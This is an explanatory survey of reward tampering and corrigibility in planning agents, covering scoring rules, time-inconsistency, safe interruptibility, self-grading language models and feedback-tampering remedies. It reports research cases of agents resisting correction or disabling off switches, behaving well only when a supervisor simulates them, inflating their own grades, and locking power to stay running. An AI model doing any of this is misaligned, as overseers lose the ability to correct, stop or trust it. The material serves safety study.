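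Until the accidents, nobody could have told from the agent's behaviour which of the two scoring rules it was using. Everitt and colleagues warn that optimizing a learned prediction of reward can look "deceptively similar" to optimizing the current reward function. A test will not reveal the difference if the agent has no chance to tamper or has never seen what tampering does.

For this to happen, the reward model has to detect whether someone has switched the setting. If its only input is a picture of the goal area, it can't distinguish the occasions when rocks earn points from those when they lose them, and it will probably predict an average. Suppose rocks earned a point in 60% of the recorded steps and lost one in the rest. The model would then predict a gain of 0.2 per step for any rock, and the planner would push rocks into the goal area without touching the setting, losing a point per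 step for each. That agent has no reason to tamper, but only because its reward model leaves out the setting's effect on rewards.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the safest option is to give the planner query access to the current reward function, so that it can run the function on any state the world model predicts. This works if the reward function is, for example, a program that counts diamonds, which can run on a simulated board as well as on a real one. But if the reward comes from a person who presses a button when satisfied, the planner can't make that person press it for a future that hasn't happened. Even a program can't be used if it needs a camera picture and the world model predicts only a short list of features. Learning to predict the reward is often the easiest way around these problems, which helps explain why so many systems do it.

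Designers who have only human judgments to work with can still avoid predicting the reward signal. In the 2019 paper's version, the agent infers a reward function from all the feedback people have given so far and scores every rollout with it. The planner treats this learned function as θₜ, and the agent doesn't forecast later feedback or the rewards that would follow from it. A learned evaluator can therefore fall under either scoring rule. A model trained to identify which outcomes people want can serve as a current reward function, while a model trained to predict the number on the reward channel also predicts how tampering would change that number.

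### Where existing systems get their scores

Going by their descriptions, well-known planners fall on both sides:

| System | What scores a rollout | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules for winning, plus a network's estimate for unfinished games | Current function |
| RoboJEPA, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWM | Distance to a goal picture | Current function |
| LeCun's proposed agent | A fixed cost module, plus a trained critic | Current function, with a learned forecast |
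| MuZero | Networks trained on received rewards and game results | Predicted reward |
| Dreamer agents, TD-MPC2 | Learned reward and value estimates | Predicted reward |

When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, the program applies the rules of chess or Go to determine who won. No series of moves can alter those rules. MuZero's search doesn't have access to the rules. In Atari games, it uses a network trained to predict changes in the score. If MuZero encountered a bug like the one in Super Mario World during training, the network would learn to predict a high reward for exploiting it.

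*TRAP* (2026) groups DreamerV3 with TD-MPC2, an agent that searches over action sequences while it acts, because both agents' behaviour depends on comparing simulated futures by their predicted rewards or values. Dreamer 4's reward network was trained only on recorded human play, so its training data included tampering only if the players did some.

Robots that plan towards a goal picture don't receive any reward, so they have none to predict. The planner compares every simulated rollout with its current goal picture. A plan to replace that picture with a photograph of the untouched scene wouldn't improve the score, because the simulated result would still be far from the original picture.

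Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for an autonomous agent includes a fixed evaluator. Its cost module contains a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which training cannot change and which measures something like the agent's discomfort. The module also contains a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. Because the critic's output is a prediction, it needs to be trained as carefully as any other learned value estimate.

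*Thoughts-as-Planning* (2026) applies planning with learned scores to language models. Its planner improves a chain of written reasoning. The state is the task together with the reasoning so far, and an action is an edit to the text. In each round, the planner generates candidate edits and uses a learned world model to simulate where each would lead after several steps. A second network, the utility predictor, scores the state at the end of each rollout, and the planner makes the edit with the highest predicted reward. To explore, it can also pick an edit at random, with better-scoring edits more likely. Like MuZero and Dreamer, it plans with a learned prediction of reward, although editing a piece of reasoning would not normally give it access to the code that computes its reward.

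*OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. Both its world model and its reward function are computer programs. The planner looks for a series of actions with a predicted reward above zero at any point. If the game does something the model didn't predict, the agent abandons the plan, collects more examples of the same kind and repairs the model. A person could read the reward program and notice if it rewarded the wrong thing, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the program estimates what the game will reward, so the planner is still predicting reward.

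The difference has little practical effect in most of these systems today, since their actions can't affect the reward function. It would matter if an agent of the same design worked on a computer where its reward function was one of the files.

### Language models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own work can get a higher reward without any hacking, by giving itself a better grade. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests whether models learn to do this. "Wireheading" is an older name for manipulating the measurement of reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. The paper's question has some practical importance because several training methods already use a model's assessments of its own answers.

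The language models in this study learn by a policy-gradient method and don't simulate futures. The results therefore show what happens to a trained policy when it controls its reward, but they aren't direct evidence about what a planner would choose.

Africa and Ting start with a short proof. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action, cheating, always produces a reward of 1, and that honest work produces at most r, which is less than 1. Cheating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can earn. Doing one step of honest work and then acting optimally is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so cheating is better in every state, however much the agent discounts future rewards, and its advantage is largest where honest work earns least.

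They then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: telling whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. There were three conditions:

- In Control, the model did the task and its reward was an external score.
- In Honest, it did the task and then graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
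- In Selfgrade, it did the same two things, and its own grade was the reward.

Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The prompts in Honest and Selfgrade were identical, so any difference between them comes from whether the model's grade affected the reward. In Honest, an outside function judged the answer, and the model's grade could not affect the result. In Selfgrade, the reward didn't depend on the answer.

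The effect was largest for summaries. Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while the external score of its summaries was only about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

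The Honest figure for summaries means that roughly 60% of the inflation there would have appeared without any incentive. Some of this may be due to the external score, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can share few of them, so a model that gave it 0.7 would count as badly overconfident. ROUGE can't explain the extra inflation in Selfgrade, though, or why Llama's summaries scored so much lower there than in Control.

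Mistral inflated its grades too, but it still got 75% of the arithmetic problems right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add up. This explanation doesn't fit their set-up well, because a correct answer in the Selfgrade condition earned nothing. It seems more likely that Mistral could already add small numbers and kept this ability through training.

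Taking the grade out of the reward eliminated grade inflation on reviews and arithmetic and reduced it on summaries. Africa and Ting don't expect this to be enough for every model. Their models were small and could cheat just by writing down a high number. A model that understood its situation better might inflate its grades even when they didn't affect its reward, for example because it expected people to use them to decide whether to deploy it.

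## What the planner assumes about its own later choices

A current-evaluator planner holds its reward function fixed only during a single act of planning, so if the reward settings change, its later plans can contradict its earlier ones. Suppose an agent on the gridworld earns one point for each rock or diamond, but halfway through the game the settings change so that only diamonds count. As Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent may first push rocks into the goal area and then push them out to make room for diamonds. This conflict is called time-inconsistency (TI), and it can arise even though each plan was the best one under the reward function in force when the agent made it.

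A designer can't make the agent keep its original reward function permanently just by declaring the function fixed. The agent would have to store the function in memory, and something could alter that memory.

A planner has to assume something about what it will do later, because a rollout consists mostly of later actions. Everitt and colleagues call a planner TI-considering if it takes into account that its later choices may follow a changed reward function, much as someone puts the alarm clock across the bedroom because they expect to want to stay in bed. A TI-ignoring planner assumes that all its later choices will follow the current function. Both planners score the future with the current function and differ only in the actions they expect.

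### Two planning algorithms

The TI-ignoring algorithm is simpler. It runs the usual planning loop with the current settings as the evaluator, so it doesn't have to predict the reward function. Planners that use a current evaluator to compare fixed lists of movements, as LeWM does with the cross-entropy method, are TI-ignoring whether or not anyone intended it, because a fixed list leaves the agent no later choices to make.

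The TI-considering algorithm uses backward induction. Like dynamic programming, it starts at the end of the game, but it has to cover every possible reward function as well as every state:

1. Go to the last step at which the agent acts. For every possible state and every possible reward function, find the action that scores best under that function.
2. Go back one step. For every state and function, try each action and simulate the rest of the game, using the later choices already worked out.
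3. Score these futures with the function in force at the step under consideration, and store the best action.
4. Repeat until the present, then take the stored action for the actual state and function.

In symbols, the value of trying action a at step k is

Q(sₖ, θₖ, aₖ) = E[ R(Sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; θₖ) | sₖ, θₖ, aₖ, πₖ₊₁, πₖ₊₂, … ]

where πₖ₊₁, πₖ₊₂ and so on are the rules for choosing at the later steps. The settings θₖ score the whole future, but the rule πₖ₊₁ picks whatever is best under θₖ₊₁. If the two differ, the planner at step k is predicting the behaviour of an agent with other goals. Everitt and colleagues accordingly draw the situation as a diagram with several agents, one for each time step.

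This makes the calculation take more computation than ordinary dynamic programming, which can store the value of each later state and reuse it. An earlier self with different settings can't use a later self's valuation, so the algorithm has to carry the later choices backwards and score them again. Two settings with two values each make four reward functions, so the algorithm also has four times as many cases to cover. If the reward function were a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, nobody could list all the versions, and a TI-considering planner would have to approximate.

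### A correction on the way to the goal

Suppose the game again lasts ten steps, but the settings are wrong at the start, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The agent can take a rock to the goal area by a short route, arriving at step 4 if the settings don't change, or by a detour, arriving at step 6. The short route passes a user who will notice the mistake and correct both settings. The agent will then drop its plan for the rock and deliver a diamond at step 5.

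| Route | TI-ignoring forecast | Score | TI-considering forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Rock in place for steps 4 to 10 | 7 | Diamond in place for steps 5 to 10 | −6 |
| Detour | Rock in place for steps 6 to 10 | 5 | Rock in place for steps 6 to 10 | 5 |

The TI-ignoring planner makes the less accurate forecast but does what the designer wanted. It scores the short route at 7 and the detour at 5, so it takes the short route. The user then corrects it, and it delivers a diamond, which is worth 6 points under the intended reward function. The TI-considering planner scores the short route at −6 and the detour at 5, so it takes the detour. It ends up with a rock in the goal area for five steps, which the designer would score at −5.

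The TI-considering planner also doesn't need to be certain that the user will be there. If it gives this a probability of p, the short route is worth 7(1 − p) − 6p, or 7 − 13p. This is less than the long route's value of 5 when p is above 2/13, so the planner takes the long route if p is above about 15%.

In the reverse case, the settings are right at the start, the agent is delivering a diamond, and the short route crosses the two squares that switch the settings. Crossing them would turn it into an agent that pursues rocks and delivers one at step 5. Every number in the table stays the same with "rock" and "diamond" exchanged, so the TI-ignoring planner again takes the short route. Everitt and colleagues describe this failure, in which such an agent changes its own settings if they lie on the quickest way to its destination. This time its intended score is −6, while the TI-considering planner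 goes around the squares and scores 5.

The two cases differ only in whether the old or the new settings were right. Neither algorithm represents that, so neither can distinguish the cases.

### Reasons to preserve the reward function

A causal influence diagram shows the general rule behind the example. For a TI-considering planner, the diagram contains the path A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The first action can change the settings, the settings determine the agent's next action, and that action affects a state that is scored using the original settings. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a TI-considering agent has an instrumental goal to preserve its reward function. This may mean taking care around the settings squares, but it may also mean avoiding the user or locking the user out.

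A TI-ignoring planner assumes that its later action, A₂, will serve the current reward settings whatever the later settings, θ₂, turn out to be. The diagram of its beliefs therefore needs no link from θ₂ to A₂, and without that link the later settings have no path to a score. Everitt and colleagues' second claim is that this agent has no instrumental goal to change or protect its reward function.

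Both claims depend on how the reward function is connected to everything else, and Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions about this.

The reward function has to be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails when others can read the function and respond to it. In open-source game theory, which studies programs that inspect each other's code before dealing, changing one's own reward function can be essential for getting a good contract. For example, a warehouse might lend carts only to robots whose reward function penalizes losing one. A robot that could deliver many more diamonds with a cart would then have a reason to add the penalty. This is also true of a TI-ignoring planner, because the benefit comes from the warehouse, not from the planner's own later choices.

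The agent also has to learn nothing useful about the world from reading the update. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and a user who knows which one updates the agent's settings with a small bonus for opening that box. An agent that can read its new settings learns where the diamond is. So it has a reason to seek the update, even if it expects to keep pursuing its present goal afterwards.

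Finally, the rewards have to be state-based. The current reward function may score rocks, diamonds and anything else in the world, but not the reward functions the agent will have later. If the current reward function awarded a point for every step at which the rock setting was +1, later settings would directly affect its score, and either planner would have a reason to switch the setting.

A TI-considering planner normally has a reason to keep its reward function, but a failed assumption can give it a competing reason to let the function change. The warehouse robot would accept the penalty for losing carts if the extra diamonds outweighed what it lost by driving more cautiously afterward.

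### Omohundro's argument and a theorem

The claim about TI-considering agents is a precise version of an older argument. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explains that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does from then on, so even a subtle change to its goals is very bad by the standards of its present goals. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books accepts an arsonist's suggestion and acquires the goal of burning them, so it then works against its old goal.

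Omohundro allows for three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored in the world. The first is a function that refers to itself, such as one whose utility is the total time for which the stored function has the value zero. This breaks the state-based assumption. The second is a function that takes up so much storage that the system would gain by deleting parts it expects never to use. This breaks the privacy assumption, because the function occupies space that the system could put to other uses. In the third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, a system adds a preference for costly revenge to its utility function and shows this to its opponents to deter them. This also breaks the privacy assumption, because deterrence works only if the opponents can see the function.

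Omohundro argued informally about almost all sufficiently powerful systems. Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked in 2016 which agents the argument really applies to, and found that it depends on how an agent computes the value of its plans. They compared three kinds of value function:

| Value function | Judges the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
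|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function of that time | Either policy | Encourages it | An agent that cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The current utility function | The current policy | Indifferent | Damage to itself |
| Realistic | The current utility function | The policy of that time | Discourages it | Resistance to modification |

The hedonistic agent, such as the chess player that gives itself a perfect score, corresponds to the reward-predicting planner. The ignorant agent corresponds to the TI-ignoring planner. It assigns the same value to two policies that do the same things in the world, even if one of them also rewrites the agent's later policy into something useless. The realistic agent corresponds to the TI-considering planner, and of the three, Omohundro's argument works only for this one.

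The theorem about realistic agents starts from an agent whose initial policy π₁ is optimal under its initial utility function u₁. The agent may rewrite its policy at any step, and πₜ is the version in force at time t. For every history h that the agent actually goes through,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value of an action, computed with u₁. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is exactly as good by the original standard as the one its original policy would have chosen.

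Suppose, for the proof, that the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to install a policy that would act worse, by the standard of u₁, after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, installing this policy would lower its expected utility compared with keeping π₁, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

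The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A rewritten policy may act badly after a move that the agent would never make, since this doesn't lower its expected reward. That is harmless as long as the agent controls its own moves. But if a fault or a supervisor forces it into such a move, the guarantee doesn't cover what it does next.

Bill Hibbard's earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), relies on a tie-breaking rule under which the agent modifies itself only if this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement, that a non-modifying optimal policy exists, is true even of ignorant agents. Adding the tie-breaking rule therefore repairs a TI-ignoring planner in their model, where rewriting the policy is a separate part of every action and the agent can always take the same step in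 the world without it. The rule doesn't help on the gridworld, where the agent can't take the short route without the change. The short route scores 7 and the detour 5, so there is no tie for the rule to break.

If u₁ is wrong, a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to change it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues draw this consequence from the theory, but it isn't part of the theorem, because the formal model contains no designers who could make such a change. A realistic agent may also turn off its own exploration. Designers often make learning agents take occasional random actions so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that never explores.

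### What indifference costs

On the evidence so far, a TI-ignoring planner looks like the safer choice for designers who expect to make mistakes, because people can correct it without the planner having to understand why. Accepting correction is only part of what designers would want from it, though. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish three properties: not preventing the user from updating the objective, actively maintaining the user's ability to do so, and avoiding changes to the world that the user may later object to and be unable to reverse. A TI-ignoring agent has the first property but, with many reward functions, lacks the other two.

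The agent has no reason to repair the cable that delivers its updates if the cable breaks, or to avoid damaging it if it is in the way. It is equally indifferent to an intruder changing its settings, because neither an intruder's change nor a user's correction affects its score.

The lack of restraint is the more serious gap. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent whose current reward function counts diamonds and which can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent predicts that its user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function once they exist, but by then neither of them will be able to stop the process. The agent starts it anyway because it scores the predicted future, including the user's regret, with its current reward function, which counts only diamonds.

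A TI-ignoring planner could even have a reason to make diamond production unstoppable. It disregards changes to its own later goals, but its world model can still predict that people will try to unplug a diamond-making machine. An unplugged machine makes fewer diamonds, so a plan that includes a lock on the power supply scores higher. The same reasoning applies to other things outside the agent that serve its goal, such as helper agents it builds to share the work.

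A TI-considering planner would also start the process, for one additional reason. It expects that its later self, once corrected, would stop making diamonds, but a machine that this later self can't switch off would keep making them.

Designers can try to add the missing caution through the reward function. In the reversed example, a total penalty of more than 2 points for stepping on the settings squares makes the TI-ignoring planner take the detour. However, a penalty for any change in the settings would also make the planner avoid the user who wants to correct it. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can write a reliable penalty of this kind for complicated environments, and suspect that answering it will require experiments.

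An agent that combines the advantages of both planners would have to guard against accidents and intruders while accepting changes from the user, so it would need some way to tell these apart. Designers can more easily decide, for each part of the agent, whether the planner accounts for future changes to it. For example, a planner might ignore future changes to its reward function but account for future changes to its beliefs, so that it protects its memory and sensors but not its goals.

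### Which learning algorithms behave like which planner

Agents that learn without simulation also make assumptions about their later choices, because they have to estimate how much reward will follow an action. Researchers have mostly studied this with interruptions, in which a person temporarily takes over the agent's actions. An interruption resembles a changed reward function because in both cases the agent will later do something other than what best serves its present goal.

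*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and carry it in. If an interrupted trip earns nothing, trips outside earn 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its designers value the outdoor work more. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually acts as if nobody would ever do so again.

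Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, they move the entry towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next state).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the Q-value of the action that the agent took next).

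Q-learning updates its estimates as if the next action will be the best one by its current estimates, so an interruption doesn't enter the calculation. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, even when it was forced by an interruption, such as a person carrying a robot inside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also repaired Sarsa with a small change to its update, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one it carried out under interruption.

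A weaker form of the result holds for an idealized planner that no real computer could run. This planner goes through a list of all computable deterministic worlds, follows the best policy for the first one that fits its observations, and occasionally explores at random. With suitable exploration, it is safely interruptible in a sense that concerns its average performance over time. So great intelligence alone does not make an agent resist interruption. But the proof covers only long-run behaviour, and an agent could do a good deal of harm in the meantime.

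Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine how it responds to interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* by splitting Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, into two versions that are both on-policy. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action that occurred. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from its own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair, and ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn about the best policy while following another. In 2017 Jan Leike and others had proposed that this difference explains why Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions, and Everitt and colleagues repeated the suggestion in 2019.

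They trained both versions, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, on two small gridworlds. An evolution strategy tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most reward. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

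| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm handled both the switch and the whisky correctly. An algorithm that ignores future interference leaves the switch alone but also ignores the effect of the whisky. Choosing between the two planners on the gridworld involves the same trade-off.

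A third test shows what an agent may do when it takes oversight into account. The agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Doing the task properly earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. An agent that chooses reality and always does the task properly would average 1.8 points.

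Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, but the supervisor caught them, for an average score of −2.6. Empirical Sarsa predicted that it would be caught in reality and chose the simulation, which works out to an average of 0.6. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7. Langlois and Everitt got the same policies in each of 100 training runs. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low scores, because their failure makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

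The environments were tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, so it is less clear how large neural networks trained with similar rules would behave. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if its records had contained the moves it selected instead of the moves it actually made, because the drunken stumbling would then have looked like part of the environment. This practical point should still apply to planners.

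A learned world model's predictions also depend on which actions its training data record. Suppose a user sometimes stops a robot by remote control. If the data pair each outcome with the movement the motors carried out, the model learns the effect of standing still, and the planner never expects an interruption. If the data pair each outcome with the movement the planner requested, the model learns that trying to drive past the user often leaves the robot stopped. The planner then has a reason to keep away from the user, even if its scoring code is TI-ignoring.

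## Evaluators that people can correct

A current-evaluator planner has no reason to find out whether its reward function is right. Even the TI-ignoring version, which lets people change the function, gains nothing by asking them to. Suppose a delivery drone is carrying a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can ask which. A correct delivery is worth 1, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the score. The drone's present utility function gives half credit for either address, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking first scores 0.4, because the present function still gives only 0.5 for the delivery, whatever the customer answers. The drone therefore guesses, and it goes to the wrong address half the time.

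The drone can see the value of asking only if it scores each future with the utility function it would have in that future. After hearing the answer, it would give full credit to the right address and fly there, so asking is worth 0.9. Daniel Dewey's value learners work this way. They average over several candidate utility functions, and the weights in each simulated future depend on what the agent would have observed by then. The rule that turns observations into weights stays fixed, so the agent can't gain by planning to replace it.

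The observations may be easier to influence, especially if they are people's answers. One can test a design by imagining a button that rewrites people's brains. If pressing it would raise the agent's expected score, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only job is a mundane one, such as delivering sandwiches.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and colleagues use the term feedback tampering for improper influence on the information that trains or updates a reward function. In an example from the 2019 version of their paper, the user wants either rocks or diamonds. The agent can visit an expert, who truthfully says which one the user wants, or a fool, who always says "rock". Picking up a rock always works, while looking for a diamond succeeds 25% of the time. The agent earns a point whenever it finds something that matches the latest answer it received.

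Suppose the expert has just said "diamond" and the agent has two actions left. Looking for a diamond twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 points. Asking the fool and then picking up a rock is worth 1 point. A reward-predicting planner therefore asks the fool. It only chooses whom to listen to and doesn't alter any code.

A current-evaluator planner keeps using the expert's answer while it plans, so it scores the rock at 0 and looks for diamonds, as the user wants. But this only works because the agent had already heard from the expert. Otherwise it would have had no reason to ask.

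### Cake or Death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a thought experiment in which both failures appear. An agent considers it equally likely that its proper goal is baking cakes or causing deaths. It can ask which is right before it acts, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths.

If the agent judges everything by its present, evenly divided values, not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking leads either to one cake, worth 0.5, or to three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem. It is solved if the agent scores each outcome with the values it will have by then, which raises the value of asking to (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

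A more sophisticated version of the problem remains after this fix. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided between cake and death, and it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. It avoids asking because it already knows the answer. If the choice were instead between three cakes and one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would go to great lengths to hear the answer.

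The agent's mistake is that an answer it fully expects has no effect on its values until somebody gives it. Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(u is correct | a) ] = P(u is correct)

The left side is the probability the agent expects to give u after taking action a, and the right side is the probability it gives u now. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must therefore already value only cake. An agent can still learn from answers it can't predict. If both answers are equally likely, asking moves the probability of each from 50% to either 0% or 100%, and the average stays at 50%. An agent that believes the fool violates the condition, because every visit moves the probability of "rock" from 50% to 100%.

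An agent can meet this condition and still prefer not to learn which goal is right. Suppose the agent will find out before it acts which goal is easy (three units) and which is hard (one unit), and a reliable source is about to say that the right goal is the hard one. If the agent avoids the source, it will pursue the easy goal, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it listens, it will produce one unit of the right thing, worth 1. It therefore prefers not to listen, even though listening would leave the probability of each goal at 50% on average. To rule this out, Armstrong requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy".

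### Rewards as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) use this condition to filter an agent's actions. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. For example, if a chess position brings a reward of 1, the agent infers that the position is a win.

Treating reward as evidence of a state's value doesn't by itself remove the agent's reason to tamper. When the agent sees a reward of 1, it concludes that the current state is worth 1, even if it has rewired its sensor to report 1 everywhere. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values an action at exactly its expected reward, so it has the same reason to tamper as a reward-predicting planner.

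Their solution compares two probabilities for each state s and reward r:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s.
- C(r | s) is the probability that s is truly worth r, given the agent's current beliefs about the utility function.

The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every reward in every state that the action could lead to. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which chess positions are wins. With a rewired sensor, it is certain to observe a 1, but it gives only a one-third probability to the state being worth 1. The rule therefore forbids rewiring the sensor. For the actions that remain, the value of action a becomes

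V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over all states s and utility functions u, B(s | a) is the probability that the action leads to s, and C(u) is the current probability that u is the true utility function. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula, so faking it gains nothing.

The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions or find out how the agent represents its sensors. However, the two sets of probabilities have to agree whenever the sensors are intact, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to specify C(u) to ensure this reliably. Their theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

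### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that protect the learning process by how they score rollouts. Both are forms of uninfluenceable learning, a term Stuart Armstrong and others used in 2020 for learning in which the agent's actions don't change which reward function it can expect to end up with.

The first design, direct learning, works like this:

1. Give every possible intended reward function a starting probability.
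2. Simulate a policy, including the answers people would give along the way.
3. Update the probabilities using those answers. This requires a likelihood, which states how probable each answer would be under each intended reward function and in each situation.
4. Score the rollout with the updated probabilities, and average over the possible rollouts.

To compare this design with the earlier ones, suppose the agent has 19 actions and has not yet had an answer from the expert or the fool. The user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and each find of the right kind earns a point. The first planner keeps using its current reward function, which values rocks and diamonds equally. The second scores the future using whatever answer it hears last. The third uses direct learning with a correct likelihood.

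| Plan | Today's function | Latest answer | Direct learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather rocks without asking | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Ask the expert, then gather | 9 at best | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Ask the fool, then gather | 9 at best | 18 | 9 |

The first planner asks nobody, the second asks the fool, and the direct learner asks the expert. The direct learner accounts for the fact that the fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, so the fool's answer would leave its probabilities at 50% and waste an action. Asking the expert also uses an action, so it is worthwhile here only if the agent has more than five actions.

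Everitt and colleagues' fourth claim about agent designs is that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for people's feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This claim requires the same three assumptions as the one about TI-considering planners, applied to people's feedback instead of the reward function.

Direct learning also gives the agent some of the restraint that a TI-ignoring planner lacks. The agent can plan for several possible goals, so it has a reason to learn more before it starts anything irreversible, such as the unstoppable diamond-making process.

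All of this depends on the likelihood. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience. The designer has to specify it. If the designer gives the fool as much credibility as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. A common approach assumes that users act more or less rationally towards their goals, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has tampered with. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent can become confident in the wrong reward function and then treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

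A correct likelihood doesn't remove every danger either. The claim still allows the agent to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it.

### Feedback under a safe policy

The second design asks what people would have said if the agent had behaved differently. The designer picks a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. To evaluate some other policy, the agent then does the following:

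1. Simulate the candidate policy to get its future states.
2. Predict the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy instead.
3. Derive a reward function from that hypothetical feedback.
4. Score the states from step 1 with this function.

In the 2019 gridworld, the safe policy stays in the left half of the board, where the agent can meet the expert but not the fool. A real visit to the fool doesn't affect the hypothetical feedback, so the agent has no use for the fool's answer. A real visit to the expert can still help, because it shows what the expert would have said under the safe policy. The scores in the 19-action example are the same as for direct learning.

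Everitt and colleagues' fifth claim is that, under the assumptions they made for current-evaluator planners, this agent's only instrumental goal for its real reward function is to make that function more informative about the hypothetical one. The designer doesn't have to specify how trustworthy each answer is. But the agent needs an accurate model of how its behaviour affects feedback, and that relationship must be the same in the real and hypothetical cases.

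This agent can ignore a real correction. Suppose a cleaning robot splashes water near a power socket and its owner forbids wet mopping there. If the robot had stayed beside the owner, as the safe policy prescribes, nobody would have made that rule. The hypothetical reward function therefore omits the rule, and the robot may keep wet mopping there.

Some question-answering systems could use a simpler version of this method. Stuart Armstrong proposed deciding at random whether anyone reads the system's answer. The system never trains on feedback about an answer that a supervisor has read, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the proposal in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. An answer that manipulates its reader therefore can't improve the training score.

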